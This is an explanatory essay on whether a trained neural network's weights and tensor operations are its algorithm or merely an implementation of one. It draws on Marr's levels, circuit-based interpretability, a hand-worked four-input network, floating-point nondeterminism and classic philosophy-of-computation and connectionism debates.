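# Whether a neural network's weights and tensor operations are its algorithm or only the implementation of one

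## What are the two descriptions of a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A training procedure sets the numbers that determine the network's behaviour by making small corrections over a very large number of examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can state exactly what arithmetic it does at every step and still have little idea how it does its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, therefore look for a different kind of description, in which they identify the parts of a network that matter for a task and say what each part does, often in a form that looks like a short program. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as finding intelligible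 algorithms that faithfully simplify "known, but opaque low-level details".

An algorithm is ordinarily a procedure of definite steps that leads from an input to a result. One plausible view is that the researchers' account gives the network's algorithm and the numbers only implement it. An opposing view, also plausible, is that the multiplications are the algorithm, since they are definite steps and the only ones the network carries out, and that the researchers' account summarises them.

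### The forward pass

Training determines the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations, the intermediate values it computes, change with every input.

The basic step takes a list of activations, multiplies it by a matrix (a rectangular grid) of weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. The multiplication makes each new number a weighted sum of all the old ones, using the weights in one column of the matrix. A standard nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A nonlinear function is necessary because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single multiplication by a third matrix, so without one in between, a hundred layers could do no more than one layer.

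A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Arrays of numbers, such as lists and matrices, are called tensors, and the arithmetic on them consists of tensor operations. The tensor description of a network lists only its weights and tensor operations, with no mention of words, tasks or reasons. It is complete, in that a person with enough paper could use it to work out any output.

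### The transformer

Most of the networks in dispute are transformers, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list starts a running sum, and every layer computes something from the sum and adds the result to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum into a score for each token that might come next.

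Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. It is the original list plus everything the layers have added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that it does no processing itself. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head multiplies the running sum at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a "query", a "key" and a "value" for that position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the larger the share of that other position's value the head takes. It adds up these shares, multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, and adds the product to the running sum. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It expands the list with one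 matrix, usually to several times its length, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the list again with another matrix. If h is the running sum before a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Current models vary both parts, though the outline holds for most of them.

Even the tensor description can be written in more than one way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the coordinates of the running sum and adjust every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behavior, though the two sets of weights might share almost no numbers. They also rewrite a layer's attention heads, which efficient code computes in one large multiplication, as separate heads whose outputs are added. This form is mathematically equivalent and much easier to reason about. They think the best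 form for running a model will probably differ from the best form for understanding it.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr (1982), who studied vision, gave the best-known statement of the contrast between algorithm and implementation. He asked what it takes to understand any machine that processes information, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The computational level describes what the machine does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing, that neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles will change the total, and that returning an item will cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the machine does it, including how it represents numbers and what procedure it uses on them. A register might use Arabic numerals, add the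 last digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation level describes the physical medium, such as wires and transistors. A child who adds from right to left with pencil and paper may be following the same algorithm as the register. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that carries out a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, because many algorithms compute the same function and many devices can run the same algorithm. The choice of representation matters because it determines which operations are easy. For example, multiplication is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

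In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that the levels are kinds of analysis, each answering a question the others leave open, rather than larger and smaller parts of the machine. They say the algorithmic level adds something even to a full list of parts and their operations, which might seem to contain the algorithm already. It picks out a pattern of organisation that would give the same result in machines built from other parts. A parts list for one machine does not show which of its features belong to that pattern.

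The top and bottom levels of the scheme are fairly easy to fill in for a neural network. The task goes at the computational level and the chips go at the implementation level. People disagree about where the weights and tensor operations go.

### Circuits

The rival to the tensor description is usually a circuit, which is a part of a network that is said to produce a given behaviour, with a stated role for each component. Barez and colleagues represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose arrows show how information flows between them. A circuit is some of those nodes and arrows. One of their examples is the induction circuit, which combines two attention heads. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the score of the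 token that followed it.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides circuit discovery into two steps, locating a part of the model and then interpreting it as an algorithm that people can understand. Researchers check the location by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing whether the model still shows the behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. This doesn't directly test the interpretation, so a set of attention heads could pass the check even if the explanation of what each head does is wrong.

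The standard for passing is also loose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "circuit" for a small set of components that recovers "a substantial fraction" of the model's performance, and warns that the set researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, which values they intervene on and how they measure the match. So a circuit is normally an approximation. A description can also be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any model has a trivial one-step description, "compute what the model computes".

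### A network small enough to work by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which both descriptions fit on a page. The task comes from psychology, where researchers have used it to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the two pairs have the same relation, which can be either "same" or "different". For two circles and two squares, the correct answer is "same" because the objects match within each pair. The answer is also "same" for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, since the objects differ within each pair. For two circles and a star with a triangle, the answer is "different" because only the circles match.

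The network receives four numbers, two for each pair. Its weights are:

```
W1 =  1  -1   0   0      W2 =  1  -1   1   0      W3 =  1
     -1   1   0   0            1  -1   1   0            1
      0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
      0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

The network multiplies the input by W1 and applies ReLU, multiplies the result by W2 and applies ReLU again, and multiplies by W3 to get one number. Zero or less means "same", and anything above zero means "different". (The published network applies ReLU to the final number as well. That turns negative results into zero and changes no verdict.)

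In the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second matches. Multiplying by W1 gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by W2 gives (1, −1, 1, 0), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 1, 0). The last step gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the verdict is "different", which is correct.

In the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs differ. The first layer gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) after ReLU. The second layer gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The output is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, so the verdict is "same", which is again correct.

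That is the tensor description, with all 36 of its weights. The short description consists of three questions: is the first pair equal, is the second pair equal, and do those two answers agree? It gives the same answer as the network on all 16 inputs made of zeros and ones. It also corresponds to the network's internal activations. After the first ReLU, the first two activations are equal exactly when the first pair is equal, and the other two are equal exactly when the second pair is. Geiger and colleagues build on this correspondence to argue that the network implements the three-question procedure, using a formal test that involves changing the activations as well as reading them.

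Someone who knows the three questions can predict the network's answer at a glance and see what the network is good for. The 36 weights alone are also enough to predict the answer, with some work, but the list contains nothing about pairs or equality. The number −0.99 can't be worked out from the three questions, and changing both copies of it to −0.5 would leave all 16 answers the same.

The network also accepts inputs other than zeros and ones, and for these the short description can fail. Geiger and colleagues state the description only for zeros and ones, so the following calculation goes beyond their example and is not a criticism of it. Let the input be (1, 0, 0.004, 0). The first layer gives (1, 0, 0.004, 0) after ReLU, and the second gives (0.996, 0, 1, 0.004). The output is 0.996 − 0.99 − 0.00396 = 0.00204, which is above zero, so the network's answer is "different". Under the short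 description, both pairs are unequal, so the results of the two comparisons match and the answer is "same".

A little algebra shows what went wrong. If a is the gap between the numbers in the first pair and b the gap in the second, the output is

|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

which is positive only when one gap is more than 199 times the other. Next to a gap of 1, a gap of 0.004 counts for nothing. It would be natural to patch the short description by reading "equal" as "equal to within 0.005", but the patch fails. On the input (0.004, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0.00004, and the verdict is "different", so here the network does register the tiny gap. There is no fixed tolerance to write in.

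The formula is a third description. It is short, holds for every input, and uses the sizes of gaps rather than yes-or-no verdicts about pairs. On the original 16 inputs it gives the same answers as the three questions, so it is unclear whether the network was comparing verdicts even there, or comparing gaps that happened to be 0 or 1. Nobody has a formula of this kind for a language model with billions of weights, where the practical choice is between the full tensor description and an account that fits imperfectly. Trained networks are also harder to read because, as Geiger and colleagues observe, training tends to spread a piece of information over many activations, so we shouldn't expect to find neat pairs of activations that match the steps of a procedure.

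Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the notion of an algorithm open, and they count both neural networks and Python programs as clear cases of computational models. By that standard the 36 weights and the three questions both qualify, so defining "algorithm" does not help much. The more interesting disagreements include whether the network runs the same algorithm after −0.99 becomes −0.5, and whether its weights are part of the algorithm, like the carrying of digits in a cash register, or part of the implementation, like the register's wires. Matching outputs are not enough to show that a network carries out a given procedure, but it is unclear what more to require, and whether a sufficiently ingenious mapping could make any network fit any procedure. Experiments have to settle whether trained networks contain anything as tidy as three comparisons, or mostly collections of rules that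 each help with some inputs. Where a short description nearly fits, as it does at 0.004, we also have to decide whether the network or the description is mistaken, and which of the two accounts, if either, determines what the network computes.

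## When do two networks run the same algorithm?

It is hard to say which description gives a network's algorithm without knowing when two networks have the same one. Changing −0.99 to −0.5 in the four-input network raised this problem, and it also comes up in everyday practice. Rounding in computer chips can make one set of weights give different outputs for the same input on different occasions. The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so very different sets of weights can also give the same outputs.

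### Rounding

The tensor description is exact if its numbers are real numbers with unlimited digits. Chips use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. It rounds 1230 + 4 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1230 + 8 to 1240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

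A large network adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation, so rounding has many chances to change the result. To see the effect on a language model, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

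This happens because a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame parallel hardware instead, on the theory that the processor cores add their contributions in whatever order they finish. But the lab points out that a typical forward pass doesn't add numbers that way, and that a graphics chip (GPU) can repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get the same result to the last bit. When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the new routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes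 how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on this fix.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses change with the number and version of the GPUs, as well as with batch size. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

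Rounding can alter a weight before the network runs. The number format bfloat16, which many language models use, keeps only eight significant binary digits, and its closest value to 0.99 is 0.98828125. With that weight, the four-input network still gets all 16 original inputs right. But on the input (1, 0, 0.0055, 0), the output rises from −0.000945 to about 0.00078, even if the chip computes everything else exactly, and the verdict changes from "same" to "different".

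The usual tensor description is exact about an ideal calculation on real numbers, which no chip carries out. A description that is exact about the chip must also give the number format and the order of every addition, and it will differ from one server to another. The lab's routines make the rounding the same every time but don't remove it. The tensor description is therefore an approximation, as a circuit is, but engineers can remove its errors by adding known facts about the hardware and software. Nobody has a similar list of facts that would make a typical circuit exact, short of putting back the rest of the network.

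### Reordering the hidden units

The four-input network has four activations after its first ReLU and four more after its second. These are its hidden units. To swap the second and third units of the first hidden layer, exchange columns 2 and 3 of W1 and rows 2 and 3 of W2:

```
W1 =  1   0  -1   0      W2 =  1  -1   1   0      W3 =  1
     -1   0   1   0           -1   1   0   1            1
      0   1   0  -1            1  -1   1   0           -0.99
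      0  -1   0   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

Of the 36 weights, 16 are now different. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the original network has (0, 1, 0, 0) after the first ReLU, and the new one has (0, 0, 1, 0). After the second ReLU both have (1, 0, 1, 0), and both output 0.01. The two networks match from the second ReLU onward on every input, because the exchange of rows undoes the exchange of columns. ReLU does not interfere, because it acts on each unit separately. It would interfere with a rotation like the one Elhage and colleagues applied to a transformer's running sum, which mixes units.

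A layer of four units has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. This network has two such hidden layers, so 24 × 24 = 576 versions of it compute the same function with different weights. In general, a layer of n units has n! orders. For 1,000 units, a small layer for a language model, n! has 2,568 digits.

On a real chip, two networks that differ only in the order of their units may not compute exactly the same function. The next layer adds the units' contributions in a different order, so the rounding can change. For example, if the contributions are 1230, 4 and 4, a chip that rounds to three significant digits after each addition gets 1230 when it adds them in that order and 1240 when it adds them in reverse.

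Even so, hardly anyone would say that the 576 versions run 576 algorithms. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme views. On one, every program is its own algorithm, which would give 576. On the other, any two programs that perform the same operation implement the same algorithm, which erases distinctions that programmers care about.

If two procedures were the same algorithm whenever they computed the same function, insertion sort and mergesort would be one algorithm. Both turn 5, 2, 4, 1 into 1, 2, 4, 5. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items in front. On a list of 1,000 items, mergesort needs at most 10,000 comparisons, while insertion sort can need 499,500.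 Programmers consider these two different algorithms, but they consider mergesort in Python and mergesort in Java the same one. A definition of "same algorithm" should explain both judgments.

### Algorithms as systems of equations

Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, questions whether an algorithm can be defined as an abstract machine that moves from state to state, because many different machines implement mergesort and it is unclear which of them would be the algorithm. One program sorts the first half of the list before the second, another starts with the second half, and a third sorts both at once. Calling them equivalent because they all implement mergesort is circular, since it assumes a definition of an algorithm.

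His solution is to identify mergesort with what its defining equations determine:

sort(u) = u, if u has at most one item
sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)), otherwise

The proof that mergesort needs few comparisons uses only these equations and the ones for "merge", so it doesn't depend on which half comes first. Moschovakis calls the mathematical object that such a system of equations defines a recursor. Two recursors are isomorphic, and so model the same algorithm, if the first can be turned into the second by reordering its equations and replacing the values in them, one for one, with matching values.

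This handles the hidden units well. The first layer of the four-input network is the system

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

and swapping two units only lists the equations in another order. By this test all 576 versions run one algorithm. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it makes no difference either, since it replaces each value of the unit with its double.

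Changing −0.99 to −0.5 preserves the answers on zeros and ones, but on the input (1, 0, 0.1, 0) it moves the output from −0.189 to 0.35, which changes the verdict. Isomorphic recursors always compute the same function, so if the network's inputs can be any real numbers, the changed network is a new algorithm. The same is true if 0.99 is rounded to 0.98828125.

Moschovakis's criterion can seem too strict. Suppose we replace a hidden unit with two copies of it, each with its outgoing weights halved. The network still computes the same function, but it has one more equation, so by his criterion its algorithm is different. Moschovakis accepts this kind of result. If a procedure computes the same value twice, he says that the version that computes it once is a different algorithm, an "optimization" of the longer one. He also admits that his relation is very fine and that applications will need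 coarser ones. Networks trained separately on the same task, such as modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), can differ by much more than a duplicate unit.

Whether two servers that add the same numbers in different orders run the same algorithm depends on which operations are taken as given. Moschovakis holds that algorithms are "relative to a set of 'given' operations". If the exact sum of any list of real numbers is a given operation, the equations don't mention the order, and the same algorithm describes every server. But no server strictly implements that algorithm, because none computes exact sums. If the given operation is rounded addition of two numbers, each order has its own equations, and a server may switch algorithms when a heavier load changes the order of its additions.

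### Algorithms as changes of state

Gurevich (2000), in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, keeps the idea of a machine but lets it work at any level of detail. He gives three conditions for a procedure to be a sequential algorithm. First, it must have a set of states and a fixed rule that takes each state to the next. Second, each state must be a logical structure (a set of elements with functions defined on them), and the rule must not depend on which elements play which role. Third, a fixed, finite list of expressions must be enough to determine what changes at each step, so that no step inspects an unlimited amount of material. Gurevich proves that an abstract state machine, a simple kind of program that he defines, can match any such procedure step for step. Blass and Gurevich, in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, answer the objection about mergesort by writing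 mergesort as a distributed abstract state machine, at what they call its natural level of abstraction.

Gurevich allows a high-level algorithm to multiply two matrices in a single step and leave the details to the implementation. According to *Exact Exploration* (2024), his conditions also cover ideal algorithms on real numbers, and even compass-and-straightedge constructions. So a forward pass in real arithmetic can be an algorithm even though no computer has run it. Transformers are hard to fit to the last condition, because an attention head attends to every earlier token at once, however long the text. Blass and Gurevich, in *Abstract State Machines Capture Parallel Algorithms*, extend the theory to procedures that do many things in one step.

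Gurevich calls two algorithms equivalent if they have the same states, initial states and rule for the next state. This definition is also very strict, since a program that sets x to 1 and then y to 2 is not equivalent to one that sets y first. Gurevich says that whether the definition is reasonable depends on one's goals. His own goal is to show that every algorithm has an equivalent machine, and a stricter relation makes that theorem stronger.

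If the states include each rounded addition, two servers that add in different orders run different algorithms. But if the state also includes the whole batch of requests, which determines a server's output, one algorithm describes both servers, even when one is busy and the other is quiet.

Whether swapping the units gives an equivalent network also depends on how one defines the states. If the units are numbered, the networks are not equivalent, because on the input (0, 1, 0, 0) one has its active unit in second place and the other in third. But one could treat the units as an unordered collection and attach each weight to the pair of units it connects. The swap would then change only which element plays which role, and Gurevich regards such states as two representations of the same thing. He adds that if the details of the representation do matter, the level of abstraction was the wrong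 one. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the choice of level to whoever writes the description.

### The case against a single definition

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no definition will capture the ordinary notion of "same algorithm", partly because competent people disagree about when it applies. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder, which takes fewer steps. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, yet a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only the subtraction version.

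Describing the two versions at a lower level doesn't settle the dispute. On a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, the natural way to divide numbers written as rows of strokes is by repeated subtraction, so the version that divides and the version that subtracts can become the same program. Blass and colleagues conclude that comparing low-level programs can end the debate too early. They also warn that such a program may be too detailed for anyone to recognise the algorithm in it. A matrix of weights can be hard to read for the same reason.

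They think the purpose of the comparison matters even more than personal judgment. Suppose one program needs another's output. It can store the whole output, which is fast but uses a lot of memory, or recompute each character when needed, which is slow but uses very little. An engineer with a small device may have to treat these as different algorithms, while someone with memory and time to spare may see the difference as an implementation detail.

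"When Are Two Algorithms the Same?" gives an example in which a chain of small changes turns one algorithm into another. Its co-author Andreas Blass alphabetises exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks in pairs. He chooses the stack size for convenience, and changing it slightly doesn't seem to create a new algorithm. But with one paper in each stack the method is mergesort, and with all the papers in one stack it is insertion sort. If each method in the chain is the same algorithm as its neighbour, and sameness is transitive, then mergesort and insertion sort are the same algorithm.

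Such a chain is easy to build from the four-input network. If a variable w replaces the 0.99, the output is |a − b| − w(a + b), where a and b are the gaps within the two pairs. For any w from 0 up to but not including 1, the network answers "different" exactly when the larger gap is more than (1 + w)/(1 − w) times the smaller, and it still gets all 16 of the original answers right. When w is 0, the network tests whether the two gaps are equal. When w is 0.5, it tests whether one is more than three times the other, and at 0.99 the factor is 199. No particular value of w marks the change from testing whether the gaps are equal to testing whether one is negligible beside the other, though these seem to be different questions. Training also works by small changes to the weights, so a similar chain connects every trained network to the random numbers it started from.

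Two networks can still clearly run the same algorithm, just as some men are clearly bald even though a chain of tiny differences connects them to men with full heads of hair. The 576 reorderings are a very clear case of sameness, at least in real arithmetic. But for harder cases, such a chain suggests that whether two networks run the same algorithm has no answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

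### Primitive operations

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, wanted to know when a computer model performs a task in the same way as a person, beyond giving the same answers. If only the answers match, the model is weakly equivalent to the person. For strong equivalence, it must also use the same algorithm.

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn argues that every algorithm presupposes a functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations that a system can perform without carrying out further steps of the same kind. A system executes an algorithm directly only if it has a basic operation for each elementary step. Otherwise it must emulate a system that does, and the emulated system directly executes the algorithm.

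Pylyshyn gives the example of looking up a name in a table. A computer that can go straight to a stored item needs about the same number of steps whatever the size of the table. A Turing machine can emulate that computer, but it has to move back and forth along a tape, so by his account its steps increase with the square of the number of entries. So he proposes, as a necessary condition for strong equivalence, that the number of steps must vary with the input in the same way in both systems. An unbranching series of operations can count as one operation if it always takes the same amount of computation, but a loop that runs longer on some inputs cannot.

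By this test, mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms, as they should be. Pylyshyn says that both have running times that grow as n log n, where n is the number of items, and distinguishes them by how the running time depends on the particular items. But insertion sort's running time is usually given as growing as n², so the two also differ in how their running times grow with n.

The test is nearly useless for neural networks. A forward pass on an input of fixed length is a long series of operations with no loops, and it takes the same amount of computation whatever the input values are. By Pylyshyn's rule, the whole pass could count as a single operation. Step counts therefore can't distinguish any two networks that compute the same function on such inputs, even if they work in entirely different ways. Reaction times, which Pylyshyn hoped would reveal people's algorithms,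 don't help either, because a forward pass takes as long on an easy question as on a hard one of the same length. A model that writes out its reasoning may take longer on hard problems, but only because it makes more passes.

Pylyshyn also uses a kind of evidence that applies better to neural networks. If a process goes through intermediate states that represent something, it is not a basic operation, and a theory has to break it down further. Such states are hard to observe in psychology. Researchers can inspect every activation in a network, but it is hard to show that an activation represents anything.

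### Are the weights a program or data?

The software that runs a network is a short program that loads the weights, multiplies matrices and applies simple functions, and it works for any network of the same shape. If this program is the algorithm and the weights are its data, then the 576 reordered networks all run the same algorithm. Under this definition, a network of the same shape with random weights also runs that algorithm, and learning to do a task doesn't change it.

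Alternatively, we can regard the weights as the program and the software as its interpreter. A Python script is also data to its interpreter, but different scripts can still express different algorithms. Gurevich makes a related point about programs that rewrite themselves. He says that what we call the program is part of the data, and that the real program is the unchanging one that rewrites it. In Pylyshyn's terms, the interpreter supplies the architecture and the script is an algorithm for that architecture. So the weights can be data for the matrix-multiplication routine and also a program for the machine that the routine provides.

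If the weights are a program, they are an unusual one. A script specifies which operations to perform and in what order. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the network's shape determines both, and the weights supply only the numbers. Pylyshyn's other test for an architecture, that it not change with a person's beliefs and goals, makes the weights' status still less clear. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is that the architecture must not change with the prompt. The multiplication routine and the weights both meet this requirement, so one could put both in the architecture and reserve "algorithm" for a procedure that the model follows because a prompt describes it. Pylyshyn warns, however, that his two tests may not pick out the same level.

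If we choose tensor operations as the primitives, the order of additions inside a matrix multiplication becomes part of the implementation rather than the algorithm. The primitive must then be "multiply to within a certain error", because the exact result varies with the load on the server. Networks that differ only in the order of their units are different programs, but they become identical when we rename the units. All networks of one shape perform the same series of primitive operations, so only the weights can distinguish a network that compares pairs from one that does something else.

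The three questions about the pairs need a primitive that these do not include, a test of whether two things are equal. If the four-input network runs the questions, it does so by emulating a machine that has this test, and Pylyshyn requires an emulation to reproduce the input and output of every elementary step. The network does this for the first two questions, because the match between the first hidden layer and the two pairs holds on any input. It does this for the third question when the inputs are zeros and ones, but not for the earlier input with a gap of 0.004. The tensor operations and the three questions can therefore be different algorithms, each relative to its own primitives, but the network runs the three questions only if we limit the inputs.

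## Do weights and tensor operations belong to the algorithm or the implementation?

Marr's account of the cash register suggests two tests for whether a description gives an algorithm. A description passes the hardware test if a machine made of different materials could also fit it, and it passes the explanation test if it explains how the machine does its task. The procedure of adding the last digits and carrying passes both tests, but a list of the register's wires and transistors fails both.

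The hardware test and the explanation test can also disagree. Many old thermostats contain a strip of brass fixed to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so in a warm room the double strip bends and switches off the heater. This explains how the thermostat controls the temperature, but it is true only of devices that use metals in this way. The tensor description of a neural network, by contrast, is equally true whether the network is computed on a graphics chip, on a laptop or on paper, but it doesn't mention the task. People who rely on the hardware test will tend to put the weights in the algorithm, while those who rely on the explanation test will tend to put them in the implementation.

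### Distributed memory

Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1980s, about much smaller networks. Connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weights, proposed that memory is distributed, meaning that the same weights store many memories and no single unit stands for a particular word or event. They hoped to replace older theories such as John Morton's logogen model, which gives every known word its own detector, called a logogen.

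The psychologist Donald Broadbent (1985) conceded that memory is probably distributed but thought this irrelevant to psychology. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), whose model he was criticising, write in *Levels Indeed!* that he held distributed storage to matter only at the level of physical implementation, while psychology belongs at Marr's computational level. He also argued that a system with separate storage locations can compute anything a distributed system can.

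Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had skipped the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong. Psychologists want to know how long a task takes, which problems are hard and how noise affects performance. The answers depend on how a system represents and processes information, as well as on which function it computes. Two sorting methods can produce the same list even though one takes much longer. Likewise, a distributed model and a logogen model may be rival theories even if they make the same predictions about some experiment, so their agreement doesn't show that one implements the other.

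One disputed case was the repetition effect, in which people recognise a word more easily if they have recently heard or read it. The effect depends on details such as whether they heard the word or read it, so the logogen model seemed to require several logogens, or word detectors, for one word. In the distributed model, anything that alters the pattern of activity can alter the effect. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore don't have to decide how many detectors a word has, and they allow "the functional equivalent of half a logogen".

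The hardware test supports them against Broadbent. Researchers usually ran connectionist models on digital computers, which have no neurons, so the models were not just descriptions of the brain's physical medium.

Many of their colleagues had a subtler objection. A compiler translates a program written in Pascal, a language designed for people to read, into assembly code, a list of elementary instructions for one kind of processor. Both versions are well above the level of the hardware. If the logogen model is like the Pascal program and the distributed model is like the assembly code, psychologists might as well use the version that is easier to read. Rumelhart and McClelland answer that the two programs match exactly only because the compiler made one from the other. Pascal programs compile into only a small fraction of the possible assembly programs, and a program written directly in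 assembly code may have only an approximate Pascal equivalent.

Training a network is like writing directly in assembly code, because nobody starts from a higher-level program. The argument therefore applies to language models too. But it shows only that an exact higher-level description isn't guaranteed to exist, and training might still happen to produce a network that has one.

Rumelhart and McClelland prefer a comparison with physics. Newtonian mechanics gives the same predictions as quantum theory over much of its range and is often far easier to use. Physicists know where it fails because they understand how the two theories are related. Rumelhart and McClelland think logogens are likewise useful approximations to what a distributed network does. They conclude that Marr's algorithmic level may contain many sublevels. The logogen and network descriptions would then both be algorithmic,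 but only the network description, which is more detailed, could be exact.

### Systematic thought

In 1988 Pylyshyn, who had proposed the test of strong equivalence a few years earlier, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can have one thought can also have related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat, for example, can also think that the cat chased the dog. Classical theories explain this by supposing that thoughts have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. The two thoughts contain the same symbols in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this system of symbols a language of thought, and say that connectionist theories are not committed to one.

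*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain why thought is systematic, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and weights, they have shown how to implement the classical theory, not offered an alternative to it.

Broadbent used "implementation" to refer to physiology, but Fodor and Pylyshyn use it differently. They suggest that a network might describe "abstract neurological" structures, which could themselves run on neurons or on a chip. A network that can run on different hardware can therefore still be an implementation in their sense, because they require only that it carry out some symbolic procedure.

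Fodor and Pylyshyn also have their own test for which levels matter to psychology. They count a level as cognitive if its states represent things in the world. They grant that connectionist models meet this condition, because connectionists label their units. In a well-known model of the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two ways, each unit stands for a feature of one of the two views. But they add that psychologists would gain nothing from learning that brain states form a network if those states represent nothing.

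The tensor description alone fails this condition because it lists numbers without a statement of what any of them represents. Adding one sentence can be enough to meet it. For the four-input network, that sentence would be that the first two activations are equal exactly when the first pair is equal. All 36 weights stay the same, but the description now begins to explain how the network compares pairs.

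### Exact laws and approximate rules

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, makes the clearest early case for two algorithmic levels, both above the level of neurons. The conceptual level consists of the concepts people consciously use, such as coffee, and rules for combining them. The subconceptual level consists of units and weights, and he says the weights play the role of a computer's program. A concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

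The units obey exact and fairly simple equations. The patterns interact in much more complicated ways, which a theorist can usually work out only approximately. Smolensky's central hypothesis is that intuitive thinking, such as fluent speech, can be described completely and precisely only at the level of units. Any description in terms of concepts would leave something out, be vague or get some cases wrong.

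One of his examples is Rumelhart and McClelland's network for the English past tense. Children often say "went" at first, then switch to "goed", and later return to "went". A traditional explanation is that they learn the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely for a while. The network uses the same weights for every verb, and they reliably produce "went" while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As the network learns more regular verbs, strong connections that favour "-ed" overwhelm the older ones, until further training adds connections that cancel the "-ed" for "go". "Add -ed" is a fair summary of much of this behaviour, but the network doesn't store it as a separate rule.

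Smolensky therefore denies that such networks merely implement symbolic programs. In his view, a network implements a symbolic program only if the program gives an exact and complete account of the network's behaviour at the conceptual level. He does, however, expect a symbolic description to fit closely when people consciously follow memorised instructions. The nearest equivalent in a language model is following a procedure spelled out in the prompt.

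For example, Smolensky would say that the four-input network's exact law is in its weights and that the three questions, which fail on the earlier input with a gap of 0.004, only approximate that law.

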